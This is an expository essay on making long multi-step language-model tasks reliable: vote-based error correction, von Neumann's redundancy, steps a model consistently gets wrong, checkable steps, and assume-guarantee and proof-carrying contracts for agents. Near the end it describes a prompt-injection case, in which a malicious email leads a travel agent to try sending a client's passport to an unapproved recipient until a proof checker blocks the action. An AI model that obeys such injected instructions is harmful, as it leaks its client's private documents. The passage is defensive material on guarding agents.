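Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a language model to play the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model handled one move: the model received the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other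 before going on to the next move.

The success rate of this vote follows from a short argument. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent, and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has some number m of wrong votes and m + k right ones, so its probability is pᵐ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ⁺ᵏ. The swapped sequence is always ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely as the original. The total probabilities of a wrong and a right result have the same ratio, so

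P(right result) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At 90% accuracy per vote, (1 − p)/p is 1/9. With a lead of k = 8 votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 43 million steps, so the risk of this happening at least once in a million steps is about 2%. The table gives the smallest lead that keeps this risk below 5%.

| Accuracy per vote | Lead needed (k) | Risk over a million steps | Average votes per step |
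|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 3.9% | 210 |
| 90% | 8 | 2.3% | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 1.0% | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 0.1% | 3.0 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 90% accuracy, making a task a thousand times as long increases the required lead by three or four votes.

Meyerson and colleagues used a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, with k = 3, and the system completed all the moves without an error. They discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because such answers were wrong more often. This filter mattered mainly because errors were not fully independent. Without the filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independence would predict. Even with the filter, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

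John von Neumann analysed the same idea for electronic circuits in 1956. To make reliable machines from unreliable parts, he proposed carrying each signal on several lines and restoring it after each operation by taking majorities. If three lines are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. The signal has to be restored throughout the computation, because most lines may have failed by the end. Von Neumann also had to allow for errors in the parts that took the majority, whereas ordinary software counts a language model's votes and hardly ever miscounts.

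Voting on a language model's outputs works roughly like contraction in a control loop, since it removes errors before they build up. But a successful vote removes the error completely, while contraction leaves a remainder proportional to ε.

Giving each call only one step also avoids the long prompts that made steps harder in Zhao's experiments. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased. Larger steps would make voting less efficient. If each vote covered 100 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only 37% of the votes would be entirely right, and wrong votes would rarely match each other.

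### Steps that the model consistently gets wrong

The formula requires p to be above one half at *every* step, and a high average accuracy does not guarantee this. Pushkin and Abbé tested voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping. It takes 195 moves for n = 13, far fewer than the million-step puzzle. In the Towers of Hanoi, the model o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time at any step, for up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right at most steps, but once n reached 12, it was wrong more than half the time at a few steps.

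At a step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer, extra votes make the result worse. If each vote is right 40% of the time and the wrong votes agree, stopping once an answer leads by three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and waiting for a lead of eight gives it only 4% of the time. Suppose 194 of 195 moves have an accuracy of 99.99% and one has 40%. The average accuracy is 99.7%, but with a lead of three, more than three-quarters of the runs still fail. A test on randomly chosen steps can easily miss such a step. If a million-step task contains one, a sample of 10,000 steps has only a 1% chance of including it.

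As a remedy, Pushkin and Abbé propose giving the model slightly more context. The system first collects several separate answers from the model about the next move. If they disagree, it has the model predict eight moves ahead, from both the current position and the previous one, and chooses the next move by a vote among these predictions. A bad move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, so the model has a chance to revise it. With this method, o4-mini could solve the puzzle up to n = 13, compared with n = 11 when it handled each step separately.

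This remedy starts only when the first answers disagree. With 13 answers, a step the model gets wrong half the time will almost certainly produce a disagreement. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, all 13 answers will be wrong in the same way about a quarter of the time, and the system will accept that answer. Using different models might help more, because Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps were largely different for each model.

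### Tasks with small, checkable steps

A reliable check on each answer would handle hard steps better than voting does. If a model is right 40% of the time and a program rejects every wrong answer, all 20 of 20 attempts will be wrong only about 0.004% of the time. If the program instead accepts one in every thousand wrong answers, about 0.15% of accepted answers are wrong. That error rate is far lower than voting can achieve at such a step, but still too high for a run of 1,000 steps.

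Decomposition works best when the relevant state fits in a short prompt, someone already knows a plan, and the next step either has one right answer or can be tested by a program. Translating a written proof into a formal language can meet these conditions because a proof checker tests each part. Some software changes also meet them if good tests exist.

The Towers of Hanoi meets these conditions unusually well because a short program solves the puzzle and the model received the strategy in its prompt. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say their experiment measures how reliably models carry out instructions, not whether they can find a plan.

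Many valuable tasks do not meet these conditions. Two good paragraphs of a literature review will not match word for word, so a voting system needs another model to decide whether they mean the same thing, and that model makes errors too. It may take months to discover that a research question was the wrong choice. Some steps, such as asking a customer a question, also cannot be repeated to compare the results.

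Even people find it hard to check single steps in ordinary agent tasks. In Fan and colleagues' study, two trained annotators gave the same label to 89.1% of steps, and three leading language models agreed with the final labels on only 67% to 72% of steps. A check that is wrong on a few percent of steps cannot establish an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Contracts between stages

Control engineers and software designers also use *assume-guarantee contracts*, which do not use distances. Each stage guarantees that its output has one property if its input has another. If each stage's guarantee implies the next stage's assumption, the guarantees combine. Small differences in wording do not matter as long as the property holds.

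Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose such contracts for agents. Their example is a care robot that must visit three rooms, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. The first layer checks the language model's plan against the instructions and rules. The second checks whether current conditions allow the plan, and might block a visit to a room during a medical procedure. The third keeps the robot's movements within safe limits while it carries out the plan.

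If each of the three layers meets its guarantee for 99% of plans, then by the union bound all three do so for at least 97%. But over 100 plans with independent failures, the probability of no failures could still be under 5%, so contracts alone do not solve the problem of long runs.

The three probabilities are also hard to obtain. The paper presents an architecture but leaves open how to estimate the probabilities from runs whose steps depend on one another, how to keep them valid as conditions change, and how to extend the method to several agents. Designers also cannot yet automatically turn informal wishes and rules, such as "Do not disturb", into precise properties that a program can test.

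*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) replaces the probabilities with proofs. Before an agent can use a tool, it must supply a formal proof that the action keeps every clause of an agreed contract, whatever the tool returns. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. If the clauses hold at the start and every permitted action preserves them, they hold after any number of actions, as with an invariant set in control theory.

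In their example, an agent arranges a trip with a budget of 2,000 euros and may send a passport only to the consulate. A malicious email tells it to send the passport elsewhere. The agent tries, but the program blocks the message because the agent cannot prove that the recipient is approved. The program does not have to recognise the attack or compare one text with another.

This guarantee depends on accurate descriptions of what the tools do and on clauses that express what the parties meant. Some clauses also need judgement. For example, the contract requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by a language model chosen in advance. The system treats these ratings as true, so any error in them carries into every later proof. The contract also limits what the agent may do but doesn't ensure that it finishes the task. If the trip is not complete by the deadline, the contract ends and the client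 gets back the agent's fee.
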